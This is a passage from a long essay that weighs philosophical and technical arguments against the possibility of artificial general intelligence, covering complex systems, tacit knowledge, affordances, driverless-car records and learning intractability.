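2. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that lets them predict its behaviour.
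3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Therefore nobody can emulate them, and AGI is impossible.

The claims about complex systems amount to the complexity premise. The strong conclusion depends on the claim that emulation is the only way to artificial general intelligence, which is a strict form of the necessity premise.

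Landgrebe and Smith therefore try to rule out the other routes to AGI, including simulated evolution. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that people could produce intelligence because evolution had already done so. In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) reply that nobody knows how to build an animal's drive to survive, or how to mimic evolutionary pressure outside highly artificial conditions. They add that evolution is more complex than the intelligent life it produced, so it would be harder to emulate.

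When Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible, they mean that mathematics itself rules it out, whatever data or hardware people have. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and say that getting around the obstacle would take discoveries even more far-reaching than the invention of calculus.

### Seven properties of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour engineers can predict from physics and logic. A car is a logic system, and so is the solar system if one considers only gravity. A logic system has a fixed "phase space", the set of all the states it could be in, with one dimension for each quantity needed to describe it. The phase space of a swinging pendulum always has two dimensions, its angle and its speed.

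Complex systems differ from this in seven ways, which Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, sets out one by one.

| Property | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing make-up | Parts come and go, and new kinds of part or behaviour appear | A child learns to walk, then to swim and to play tag |
| Interactions that depend on the parts | Different kinds of part affect each other differently, and a part can change its role | A cook, a waiter and a guest deal with each other differently, and the waiter may become the manager |
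| Overlapping forces | Several basic physical forces act at once | Gravity pulls on a drop hanging from a tap while electrical attraction between molecules holds it together |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over the system's possible states do not reveal what it will do | Children in a playground form patterns that can change at any moment |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down | Soup keeps churning for as long as the stove is on |
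| Context dependence | The system's parts and behaviour change with its surroundings | A housefly behaves erratically once it is trapped behind a window pane |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start become large ones later | Forecasters cannot say whether it will rain on a particular street a month from now |

Landgrebe and Smith give the examples of the child, the playground and the housefly. They also stress that what a complex system does next may depend on its distant past, as when a harmless remark offends someone because of a quarrel years earlier.

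A brain clearly has most of these properties, but chaos is less certain. The philosopher Simon notes that researchers disagree about whether a healthy brain is chaotic or only operates near the boundary between order and chaos.

### What counts as an adequate model

The argument does not require a perfect model. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) quotes the book's two key definitions. A model is "synoptic" if engineers can use it to build a system or emulate its behaviour, and "adequate" if what they build meets all the requirements they set. An adequate model may be approximate, provided its errors do not affect whether those requirements are met. A forecast of likely showers is adequate for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not for someone who must know the minute the rain will start.

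Landgrebe and Smith also accept that models can capture parts of a complex system, such as the rhythm of a heartbeat or of sleep, but they deny that any model could capture enough of a brain to produce intelligent behaviour in a changing world.

Their short general argument for this is that a running program is a process of the computer, and a computer is a logic system. They infer that a program can only be a true model of a logic system, though it may roughly approximate a complex system. Simon replies that they confuse what a model is made of with what it is a model of. He points to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a rule about their neighbours. The rule is simple, but one has to run a pattern to find out what it will do. A predictable machine can therefore produce behaviour that its owner has no shortcut for predicting. Simon thinks the book's case-by-case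 survey of modelling methods is much stronger than this general argument, and he grants for the sake of discussion that some complex systems have no adequate model.

### Why they think training data would not help

Modern AI developers train networks on examples instead of writing a model of intelligence by hand. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this does not avoid the problem. A trained network works on new cases only if its examples represent them, which requires both to come from the same stable statistical distribution. A non-ergodic system has no such distribution, so examples record only how it behaved in the past, and the network will eventually meet cases its training did not prepare it for. Landgrebe and Smith reject reinforcement learning for the same reason, since nobody could generate a realistic series of rewards for a machine to learn from.

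Their main illustration is a self-driving car in San Francisco. A flock of birds might fly low over the road just as a child runs after a ball, or a confused pedestrian might stumble across in fog that scatters the headlights. Saba draws a further difficulty from their account, which is that once many cars drive themselves, they change the traffic, so data from before their arrival no longer describe the roads.

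Conversation raises a similar problem, because each reply depends on what came before. If a speaker had 1,000 possible replies at each turn, four turns would allow 10^12 conversations. But large numbers alone do not prevent learning. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, and AlphaGo beat the best human players after training on a tiny fraction of them, because positions share patterns. Landgrebe and Smith answer that Go has fixed rules and a confined setting. Their argument therefore depends on the world changing in ways that past data do not reveal, rather than on the number of possibilities.

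Their predictions about particular technologies have held up poorly. In 2021 they wrote that chatbots still seemed unable to book a flight smoothly, and that a machine that could respond spontaneously over a long conversation could never be built. *Your Book Review* (2023), by an anonymous reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, cited language models as the best evidence against the book. The reviewer thought the models had already mastered grammar and were making progress on meaning. Later models hold long conversations on whatever subject the user chooses, and driverless taxis now carry passengers through San Francisco.

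The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument of the first. It adds a chapter on the limits of physics and an application of the argument to large language models, which Landgrebe and Smith regard as pieces of mathematics that cannot think, feel or will. They have also called ChatGPT "narrow" AI because, they argue, it can respond only to prompts related to its training material. But that material covers a large share of everything people have written about, so a system can be narrow in this sense and still do a very wide range of intellectual work.

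These successes do not refute the argument, because a machine that handles most situations may still fail in a sufficiently strange one. But they make it harder to say where the mathematical limit lies, since two tasks that the authors cited as beyond it turned out to be achievable.

The argument about data also has a gap, because people too learn from a limited and unrepresentative sample of the world. Someone who grows up in a village and moves to a city has had no training examples from the city, yet usually manages. If all learning required a stable distribution, people could not do this either. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that the brain is not a computer and copes in some other way. But then the argument about data depends on their separate claim that no computer could do what the brain does.

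### No known method or no possible method

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) disputes Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can model a complex system. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, argues that they assert that no mathematics could ever model such systems but give evidence only that no currently known mathematics can. They often write that "existing" or "known" mathematics falls short, which leaves room for new mathematics.

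Landgrebe and Smith cite the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. In the 1930s, Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, because the existence of such a program would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith give no comparable proof about brains. They rely partly on the pessimism of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Saba similarly objects that "never" is a very long time and that someone may yet discover the mathematics that mental processes require.

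The two authors have since explained the restriction differently, saying that human mathematical ability probably has biological limits and can describe only regularities, so it can never describe irregular systems. This may be true, but it is a claim about human psychology, not a theorem. That weakens the comparison with perpetual motion, which well-established physical laws rule out.

Rapaport adds that a standard textbook on complex systems, by Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek, rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and calls them "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith, who rely heavily on this book, reply that "algorithmic" here refers to processes that run in nature, not programs on computers. Even on that reading, the textbook does not support the claim that nobody will ever understand these processes.

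Simon considers the same claim using a practical example. No general exact formula describes the motion of three bodies pulling on each other by gravity, yet NASA's DART mission struck an asteroid 160 metres across, some 7 million miles away, and changed its course. When people badly need a good enough approximation, they often find one. But the example is weaker than it looks, because asteroids do not acquire new kinds of behaviour. Simon also notes that even NASA cannot forecast the weather a month ahead.

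### Predicting a system and building another one

Suppose that nobody will ever predict what a particular brain will do. It does not follow that nobody can build something that works like a brain. A very simple chaotic system, the logistic map, shows the difference. It turns a number x between 0 and 1 into another such number by the rule

x → 4x(1 − x).

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then about 0.538, 0.994 and 0.022. Nothing about it is random, but long forecasts fail. To see why, write x as sin²θ. Since 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), each step doubles the angle θ, and with it any error in the angle. An error of one part in ten billion, or 10^−10, grows after n steps to

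2^n × 10^−10.

An error that starts at one ten-billionth of its full size and doubles at each step reaches full size when 2^n = 10^10, which gives n = log₂ 10^10 ≈ 33. The forecast is therefore worthless after about 33 steps. Measuring the starting value ten billion times more precisely would extend the forecast by only another 33 steps.

A second run from a slightly different start soon takes a completely different path, but its long-run statistics are the same. From almost any starting point, x averages one half and spends about 20% of its steps below 0.1, about 20% above 0.9, and only about 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. The rule is therefore enough to build another system of the same kind, even though predicting where one particular run will be at step 50 would take an impractically exact measurement.

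Simon notes that forecasters cannot say to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build a simulated storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. He argues that the brain's complexity similarly rules out, at most, an exact copy that would make every choice a particular person would make. That limit matters to people who hope to live on as software, but an AGI needs only to be another system with human-level intelligence. Identical twins, for example, are both intelligent even though neither can predict everything the other will do.

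Simon argues that an AGI need not behave like a typical human. Drum machines of the 1980s could not reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing, but people still made music with them. To prove that a machine lacks intelligence, a critic must show that it leaves out something essential to intelligence, not just something typical of humans.

Saba reaches a related conclusion from programming. In LISP, programmers can write programs that change their own instructions as they run. No general method can predict what all such programs will do, because that would mean solving the halting problem, but ordinary computers run them without difficulty. Engineers can therefore build things whose behaviour they cannot predict. Landgrebe and Smith anticipated something like this objection. They say that every working device has, or could have, an accurate mathematical model, and that a neural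 network is an algorithm, however long. But if a network's own algorithm counts as its model, the need for a model would be an obstacle to building the network only if engineers also needed a model of the brain.

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer suggests that the complexity argument really counts against AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. On this view, people may well build a general intelligence, but because they can't predict its behavior, they will never be able to prove formally that it is safe.

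### How good the model has to be

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that even another system of the same kind would have to cope with weather, markets and other people, none of which anyone can model adequately. Simon says that "cope" is ambiguous here. If it means mastering these things as someone with an adequate model could, then people do not cope. They pack both sunscreen and an umbrella because they can't be sure of the weather. If it means muddling through, rough rules are enough, and a computer can follow them. Landgrebe and Smith say that they never made the argument Simon reconstructs, but they come close to it in their 2021 paper, where they claim that an intelligent machine would have to cope with interactions that nobody can model.

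Rapaport thinks that incomplete models are necessary, because anything that tried to take in every detail of its surroundings would be too overwhelmed to act. He borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which a description of every atom of gas in a balloon would only distract the balloonist. Similarly, a self-driving car does not need a mathematical proof of safety to drive better than a person. Rapaport sometimes writes as if Landgrebe and Smith demanded perfection, which they deny, and their definition of "adequate" supports them. But they still have to show that every imperfect model would fall short of what intelligence requires, and the seven properties alone do not show this.

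### What the critics can still say

The logistic map is an easy case, because its rule is known and never changes. If the multiplier in the rule changed from 4 to 3.2, x would eventually alternate between about 0.51 and 0.80, and the old statistics would no longer apply. Nobody could have foreseen this from a record of earlier runs. Landgrebe and Smith believe that brains and their surroundings keep changing their own rules in this way. A programmer who knew how the multiplier changed could include those changes in the program, so change is not an absolute barrier. But nobody knows all the rules by which a brain changes, and the long-run statistics of its behaviour would not be enough to work them out. The distinction between predicting and building therefore answers the objection that brains are too chaotic to copy, but not the objection that we don't know their rules.

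The seriousness of this ignorance depends on how much detail a model needs. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer notes that in 2023 researchers still could not model the behaviour of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, although they had mapped its wiring. Rapaport asks what turbulence, one of the authors' favourite examples of an unsolved problem, has to do with thinking. The authors answer that the brain's blood vessels are full of turbulence and that its electric currents spread in similar patterns. This shows that turbulence is present, but not that thought depends on its exact course. A person's blood flow changes when they climb stairs, but they can still do arithmetic. Still, critics can fairly say that nobody yet knows how much detail a model can safely leave out.

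If no such level exists, the weak conclusion follows, at least for copying a finished brain. The strong conclusion would still require Landgrebe and Smith's first step, that emulating the brain is the only way to build an AGI. Rapaport rejects this step because most AI researchers want to find out how much of thinking a computer can do by any method, not to copy a brain. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer adds that the brain handles much besides intelligence, so it is unclear how many of its processes a machine would need. To defend the first step, its supporters need to identify a specific ability that general intelligence requires and that no other kind of machine could have. Their best candidate is the ability to deal sensibly with a situation unlike any before it.

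## Whether a machine can cope with an open-ended world

Other critics see the difficulty in the world a mind has to deal with. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began this line of criticism in the 1960s. He argued that people handle new situations through skills they cannot put into words and a sense of what matters, and that they acquire both by having a body and growing up in a culture. Some biologists have since added that only living things can discover new possibilities in their surroundings. Either claim, if true, would identify the ability that the complexity argument left unspecified.

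### Skills that nobody can write down

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired Dreyfus as a consultant. The leaders of its AI project thought his report was nonsense and opposed publishing it. RAND finally released it, and it became the most requested report in the organisation's history, according to *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020). Dreyfus later expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

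AI programs of that period mostly followed rules that people had written out. Dreyfus objected that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot state it. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the term, gave the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to the left steers to the left, and so stays upright by riding a series of small curves. For a lean of angle θ at speed v, the curve needed to keep balance has a curvature of

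κ = g tan θ / v²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the same lean requires a curve only a quarter as tight. Few cyclists know this, and learning it would not help them ride.

With his brother Stuart, Dreyfus extended the point to expertise in general. Unlike beginners, experts mostly do not follow explicit rules. When they try to state rules for what they do, they usually fall back to a lower level of skill, so a program built from those rules would miss much of what they can do.

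Neural networks overcame this obstacle by learning from examples. Probably nobody could list every feature that distinguishes a cat from a dog, but a network can learn to tell them apart. Fjelland, who defends Dreyfus, accepts that AlphaGo handles tacit knowledge too. Expert Go players often say only that a position has "good shape", yet the program learned to judge such positions. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, suggested that a better title for Dreyfus's book would have mentioned only logical, rule-based systems that do not learn. Fjelland quotes their remark in a later article, *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024).

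### Being in the world

Fjelland still agrees with Dreyfus that computers cannot acquire general intelligence, because they are not "in the world". He argues that Go belongs to an idealised world, like that of theoretical physics, which exact rules describe completely. People live among hammers, chairs and other people, and they understand what a hammer is because they grew up in a culture that uses hammers.

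Fjelland's case rests in part on the claim that computers cannot master causes because they cannot intervene in the world. Google once estimated the spread of flu from searches that tended to rise along with it. In 2013 its estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was twice the official US figure, probably because some of the searches followed the season rather than the disease. Statisticians write P(E | C) for the probability of E when C happens to be present, and P(E | do(C)) for its probability when someone brings C about. A storm is more likely when a barometer is falling, but pushing the needle down does not make a storm more likely.

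His own examples weaken that conclusion. During a cholera epidemic in London around 1850, the doctor John Snow compared households by water supplier. He found 315 deaths per 10,000 households supplied by a company that drew water from a polluted stretch of the Thames, and 37 per 10,000 among those supplied by another company. Researchers also established that smoking causes lung cancer without asking one group of people to smoke for decades and another to abstain. Both Snow and the smoking researchers relied heavily on records and on assumptions about what else could explain the pattern. Most other people learned about smoking by reading or hearing about it. Some programs can also intervene in a limited way. A coding system tests a cause when it changes a line of software, runs it and checks the result.

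Fjelland also questioned Mitsuku, a chatbot that won a yearly Turing-test competition five times between 2013 and 2019. Mitsuku correctly answered a question about who holds whose hand in a handshake, but called the question dumb and could not explain why. Current language models handle such exchanges easily, so Mitsuku's failure did not reveal a permanent limit.

Fjelland makes a better case with a story by the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist treats patients who have nightmares, suicidal thoughts and a terror of being watched by people who mean to hurt them. They all get worse despite the treatment, because the office is in Buchenwald, a Nazi concentration camp. Knowing where the patients are explains their condition, while studying their brain chemistry would not. Yet readers who have never been near a camp understand this explanation from a single sentence. Fjelland thinks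 they understand it, to some degree, because they too live in the world. Even if he is right about people, that does not settle how much a system could learn from words alone.

In the 2024 article, Fjelland endorses Landgrebe and Smith's argument about complex systems and says it shows Dreyfus was basically right. He borrows their example of a pause in conversation, whose proper length depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on their social standing, and on whether one of them has just looked at a phone. He adds that a computer cannot distinguish an object from a representation of it, so chatbots will always be unreliable. This is a reasonable worry about a system that can check text only against other text. It applies less to a system with a camera or a way to test its answers, because that system can check its representations against the world.

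### Knowledge without direct experience

Studying people born blind can show how much someone can learn about an experience they have never had. The philosopher John Locke thought that they could memorise facts about colour but not understand it. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues tested this in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be the same colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations for why things have the colours they do. The blind participants had apparently learned more from conversation about how colour works than about which colour each thing is.

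Blind people have bodies and other senses, however, so their success does not show what a system with no senses could learn. In a more direct test, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is, less close on sensory qualities, and least close on how much a word involves moving body parts such as the hand or foot.

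This supports Dreyfus's idea that bodies contribute something that text conveys poorly. But models also trained on images were closer to people on features related to vision, so they had learned some of the missing knowledge from pictures, without growing up or being alive. The study also compared ratings of words, and a model could rate "kick" oddly but still reason well about a football match, though the gap is likely to matter more for a robot that has to kick a ball.

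### New uses for old objects

Andrea Roli, a computer scientist, and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman give the critics' case a more formal shape. Their argument relies on the idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that an object or situation offers to a particular agent. A step offers a person the chance to climb, and a locked door prevents them from entering. In simplified form, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue as follows:

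1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because new goals and situations keep creating new ones.
2. One use does not follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm works by deduction within a fixed "ontology", the set of things, properties and relations that its designers have built in, directly or indirectly.
4. An algorithm therefore cannot find a use that was not already implicit in its ontology.
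5. Organisms do find such uses, and general intelligence requires the ability to do so.
6. Therefore no algorithm can be generally intelligent.

They illustrate the second step with an engine block, which can power a car, serve as a tractor's chassis, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down papers or crack coconuts on one of its corners. Knowing that it makes a good paperweight isn't enough to work out that it can crack coconuts.

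For the third and fourth steps, Roli and colleagues compare a program to a box of LEGO bricks. The bricks fit together in an enormous number of ways, but the maker has decided how any two can join. Someone who adds sticky tape and a cutter can make things the bricks' design did not provide for, and they think human inventiveness is like this. Their example is someone who stops a leaking ceiling, without a plan, using a cork, a rag soaked in wax and some duct tape. They think animals have this ability too, citing crows that solve problems in several steps, and that even bacteria have it to a very limited degree.

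### Opening a tin with a screwdriver

One of their own examples provides a test. Suppose that a robot with a camera and an arm has to open a tin of paint, and the only tool within reach is a screwdriver. Roli and colleagues are right that nobody could give it a complete list of a screwdriver's uses. But the robot does not need one. It needs a way to judge whether an object would serve a purpose, which one can write as

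s = f(object, situation, goal),

where s is a score for how likely the attempt is to succeed. A list covers only the cases that someone has entered, whereas a function also gives answers for cases that nobody has considered. Whether those answers are any good depends on how well training has shaped f. Networks that tell cats from dogs already work this way. So "cannot be listed" does not entail "cannot be handled by a learned rule".

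The lack of a logical link between an object's uses is not a barrier either. Being able to turn screws does not imply being able to open tins, but both uses depend on the same physical properties. A screwdriver is stiff, narrow at the tip, and long enough to act as a lever. If it is 20 centimetres long and rests on the rim of the tin one centimetre from its tip, the hand pushes down 19 centimetres from the pivot, so the tip lifts the lid with about 19 times the hand's force. A robot that had learned how stiffness and leverage work could predict either use from the screwdriver's properties, without deducing one from the other.

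Roli and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that a program could discover that an engine block cracks coconuts if it had a list of the block's properties, including its hard, sharp corners, and was told that such corners break breakable things and that coconuts are breakable. They object that someone would have to choose these facts in advance, and that no list of an object's properties is complete.

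A program with a fixed formal vocabulary can still represent things its designers never defined. The robot's lowest-level vocabulary never changes, because its camera always delivers a grid of numbers. But a black-and-white image of a million dots, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256^1,000,000 forms, a number about 2.4 million digits long. The designers do not have to define "sharp" or "useful as a lever" in terms of these dots, because training can produce internal patterns that respond to such features if they help with the task. People likewise settled on the English alphabet long before anyone used it to spell "screwdriver", and it did not stop later writers from expressing new ideas with the same letters.

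A machine's sensors limit what it can perceive directly. A robot with only a camera cannot feel that a screwdriver is magnetic, although it might see a screw cling to the tip. Similarly, people cannot sense radio waves, but they discovered them by building instruments that could.

Roli and colleagues answer the objection that learning systems form their own categories by saying that the ontology is still implicit in the algorithm, the training data and the measure of success that the designers chose. This reply makes their claim very hard to test. If a robot found a use for a screwdriver that nobody had thought of, a critic could say that the use was implicit in the robot's training. One could equally say that a person's inventions were implicit in their brain, body and past. To separate organisms from machines, the critics need a way to identify what is implicit before anyone sees the result.

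Roli and colleagues have a stronger point about problems with several steps. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and the only tool available is an engine block. By moving at random, it might discover that the block is hard, but it would not know that this was progress and that moving the block to the left was not. They conclude that the robot could succeed only by luck. This is a serious difficulty for a machine that learns by trial and error alone. A machine with a world model could predict the effect of each step before taking it, and one trained on text could draw on what people have written about breaking hard shells. Both would still rely on earlier learning, as a person does when reaching for something heavy.

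### Small worlds and large worlds

The critics' best answer is that people supplied the goal in that function. Someone told the robot to open the tin, and its designers decided what counts as success. Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm cannot want anything, so nothing matters to it, and it therefore cannot tell what is relevant.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, develops this by distinguishing "small" from "large" worlds, a distinction he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Although chess has an astronomical number of positions, it is a small world because the rules define every legal move. In a large world, information is often scarce, ambiguous or misleading, and problems do not come with a clear starting point and a fixed set of options. Organisms live in a large world and must work out what problem they face before they can solve it.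 Jaeger thinks that algorithms operate only in small worlds, because they process only data in a format that someone has specified.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, support this with a regress argument. Before a program can search for a solution, it has to select which features of the situation to consider. If it selects them by searching, it must first limit that search to features worth considering, and so on without end. AI researchers have long known a version of this as the frame problem. Jaeger and colleagues infer that organisms, which do pick out what is relevant, cannot do so purely by computation.

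But the regress ends once a system can pick out features without another search. Evolution gives organisms such starting points. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison using a simple mechanism shaped by natural selection, and it does not need to consider what else might be relevant. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger himself describes innate behaviour as a store of past trial and error, which works as long as the surroundings do not change too fast. Training could give a machine similar starting points, with the same weakness when conditions change. Neither evolution nor training guarantees that a system will notice what matters in every situation, and people often fail to notice it too.

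In the same interview, Jaeger said that there had been "absolutely zero progress" on the frame problem since the 1950s. He also said that the limitation follows from how computers work, so his argument is not empirical. That protects the argument from counterexamples but also makes it of little use for predicting which tasks a machine will fail at.

Roli and colleagues make several concessions about practical tasks. They compare their claim to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. They note that number theory still works for most problems, and that statements outside it are exceedingly rare in practice. Similarly, they say, researchers can always extend a model of an organism to include behaviour it missed, although the process never ends. They also allow that computers may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities".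 An AGI need not do everything that any organism could do, and people also leave many problems unsolved.

### Goals of one's own

Jaeger argues that organisms differ from machines because organisms make themselves. A cell's metabolism produces chains of amino acids, which fold into working proteins only if conditions inside the cell, such as acidity and salt concentration, are right. Proteins in the cell's membrane maintain those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves. Metabolism also produces the membrane and its proteins. Each process depends on the others, and the cell dies if it can't keep them all going.

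According to Jaeger, this gives every organism the goal of staying alive, which nobody assigned to it. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it helps the bacterium survive. A computer program has nothing similar at stake, since someone can store it, delete it and load it again without affecting how well it works. Its goals always come from outside, even when it has considerable freedom in how to pursue them.

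In *The Cyborg Myth*, the text of a February 2026 talk, Jaeger argues that a program running the factory that makes its own hardware would still depend on someone outside the system, because another factory would have to make that factory's machines, and so on. Cells avoid this regress because their parts make one another. Jaeger thinks linking computers in a network or putting them in robots does not help, because software still cannot build the hardware that runs it.

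Self-manufacture is a real difference between cells and present-day computers, but its connection with intelligence is less clear. Moss and bacteria make themselves but lack general intelligence, so self-manufacture is not sufficient for it. To show that it is necessary, Jaeger has to show that a system cannot reason well about a goal unless that goal came from its own need to survive. People often work towards goals that others have set. An engineer whose employer wants a bridge must decide for herself which facts about the river matter, and her reasons for caring about her job do not help her decide how deep to dig the foundations.

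Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Jaeger counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, along with reasoning, learning and common sense. If those goals must arise from being alive, a machine that does not make itself fails by definition. If AGI means the ability to do the intellectual tasks people do, the origin of a machine's goals matters only when it affects performance. It might well affect performance when the task is to decide what is worth doing, as when a scientist chooses a research question. But a machine with a broad assignment, such as finding treatments for a disease, also has to set many narrower goals for itself.

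Jaeger does not rule out that a computer could imitate a self-producing system. He accepts that simple simulations already reproduce some of the dynamics, but doubts that any could capture everything a living thing might do. He also thinks engineers might one day create general intelligence with a radically different kind of machine, and that it is more likely to come from a biological laboratory. His conclusion therefore applies only to algorithms running on current kinds of computer.

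### Replacing a living cell

*The Cyborg Myth* also challenges the thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with artificial devices. A wooden ship can survive the replacement of all its planks because each plank has a fixed job, but Jaeger argues that a neuron has none. It exchanges chemical signals with many kinds of cell and maintains itself, and its behaviour depends on its history. Nobody could list everything a neuron might do, so nobody could be sure that a device did all of it. The surgeon would also have to make each replacement while the brain was running, and the interruption might do harm.

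These points show that the thought experiment assumes more than it proves, but not that the replacement would fail. A device might do enough even if we can never be sure that it does everything a neuron does. In the interview with Brain Inspired, Jaeger agreed that a person with a few artificial neurons would remain the same person, at least for a while, and that the brain has much redundancy. He expected a complete replacement to fail at some point unless the devices could improvise as living cells do, but said that experiments would have to settle the question.

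In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, the biologist Michael Levin, who studies goal-directed behaviour in cells, objects to the sharp line between organisms and machines. He agrees that no machine metaphor fully captures a living thing, but he says the same about machines, because a formal model of an algorithm does not capture everything the algorithm can do. He thinks the critics underestimate machines by assuming people fully understand whatever they have built. He also asks why natural selection could produce minds by trial and error when engineers, who can use the same method along with deliberate design, could not.

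Levin's argument challenges Jaeger's method of deriving a machine's limits from an abstract description of it. Levin would rather find those limits by experiment. His argument does not prove that computers can become generally intelligent.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars test whether a machine can cope with an open-ended world, because they operate among people on ordinary roads, where nobody can list every situation in advance. By June 2026, cars from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

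Independent researchers found much the same. In a study of four cities, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted only crashes that people would normally report to the police, and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Streetsblog NYC (2026) adds that they had 81% fewer injury crashes and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

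But on 5 November 2026, three of the cars drove into a section of freeway near San Francisco closed for construction. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

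Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and changed their software after several entered closed ramps and construction zones in April and May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also describes cars that drove into flooded streets, passed school buses that had their stop signs out, or shut down during a power cut. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context". Dreyfus made much the same complaint about computers in general.

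The good crash figures do not refute that complaint, because an average can hide serious weakness in unusual conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mile in every thousand is unusual, and that human drivers have the same crash rate, 1, on all miles. If a driverless car has a rate of 0.1 on ordinary miles and 80 on unusual ones, its overall rate is

0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 80 ≈ 0.18.

That is 82% below the human rate, even though the car is 80 times as dangerous as a person when something odd happens. Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars are anywhere near this bad, but the overall figure alone could not rule it out.

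The freeway incidents do not confirm the argument about affordances either, because a closed lane is foreseeable. Waymo's engineers knew about construction zones and had already tried to correct the cars' response to them, so the failure shows that their method did not work well enough on a familiar problem. To compare the cars with people, one would also need to know how often human drivers enter closed lanes.

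The record fits a more limited version of Dreyfus's view. A machine can do better overall than people in an open-ended environment and still misjudge situations that most people would understand at once. This one handled most of the situations it met, although programmers had not given it a list of them all. But it could not reliably tell when the usual rules of the road no longer applied, even after six months of corrections.

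## Whether learning a human mind from data is feasible

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that learning from examples cannot produce a human-like mind in any realistic amount of time. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they accept that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program for a human-like mind exists. But they claim to have proved that finding this program from examples of human behaviour is computationally intractable. If they are right, they have given the complexity premise the kind of mathematical proof that Landgrebe and Smith did not supply, at least for machines that learn from data.

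### Tractable and intractable problems

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, n. They call a problem tractable if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to run the second method.

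NP is the class of problems for which a proposed answer can be checked quickly, even if no one knows a quick way to find one. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would provide a quick method for solving every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no such method exists, but no one has proved it.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A method counts as a solution only if it works on every possible input, so an NP-hard problem can still have many easy inputs.

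### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real engineer. Ingenia's data contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. The string for s has length n. The examples come from a distribution D, which determines how often each pair turns up.

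Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that people might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than a limit K, whose output A(s) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

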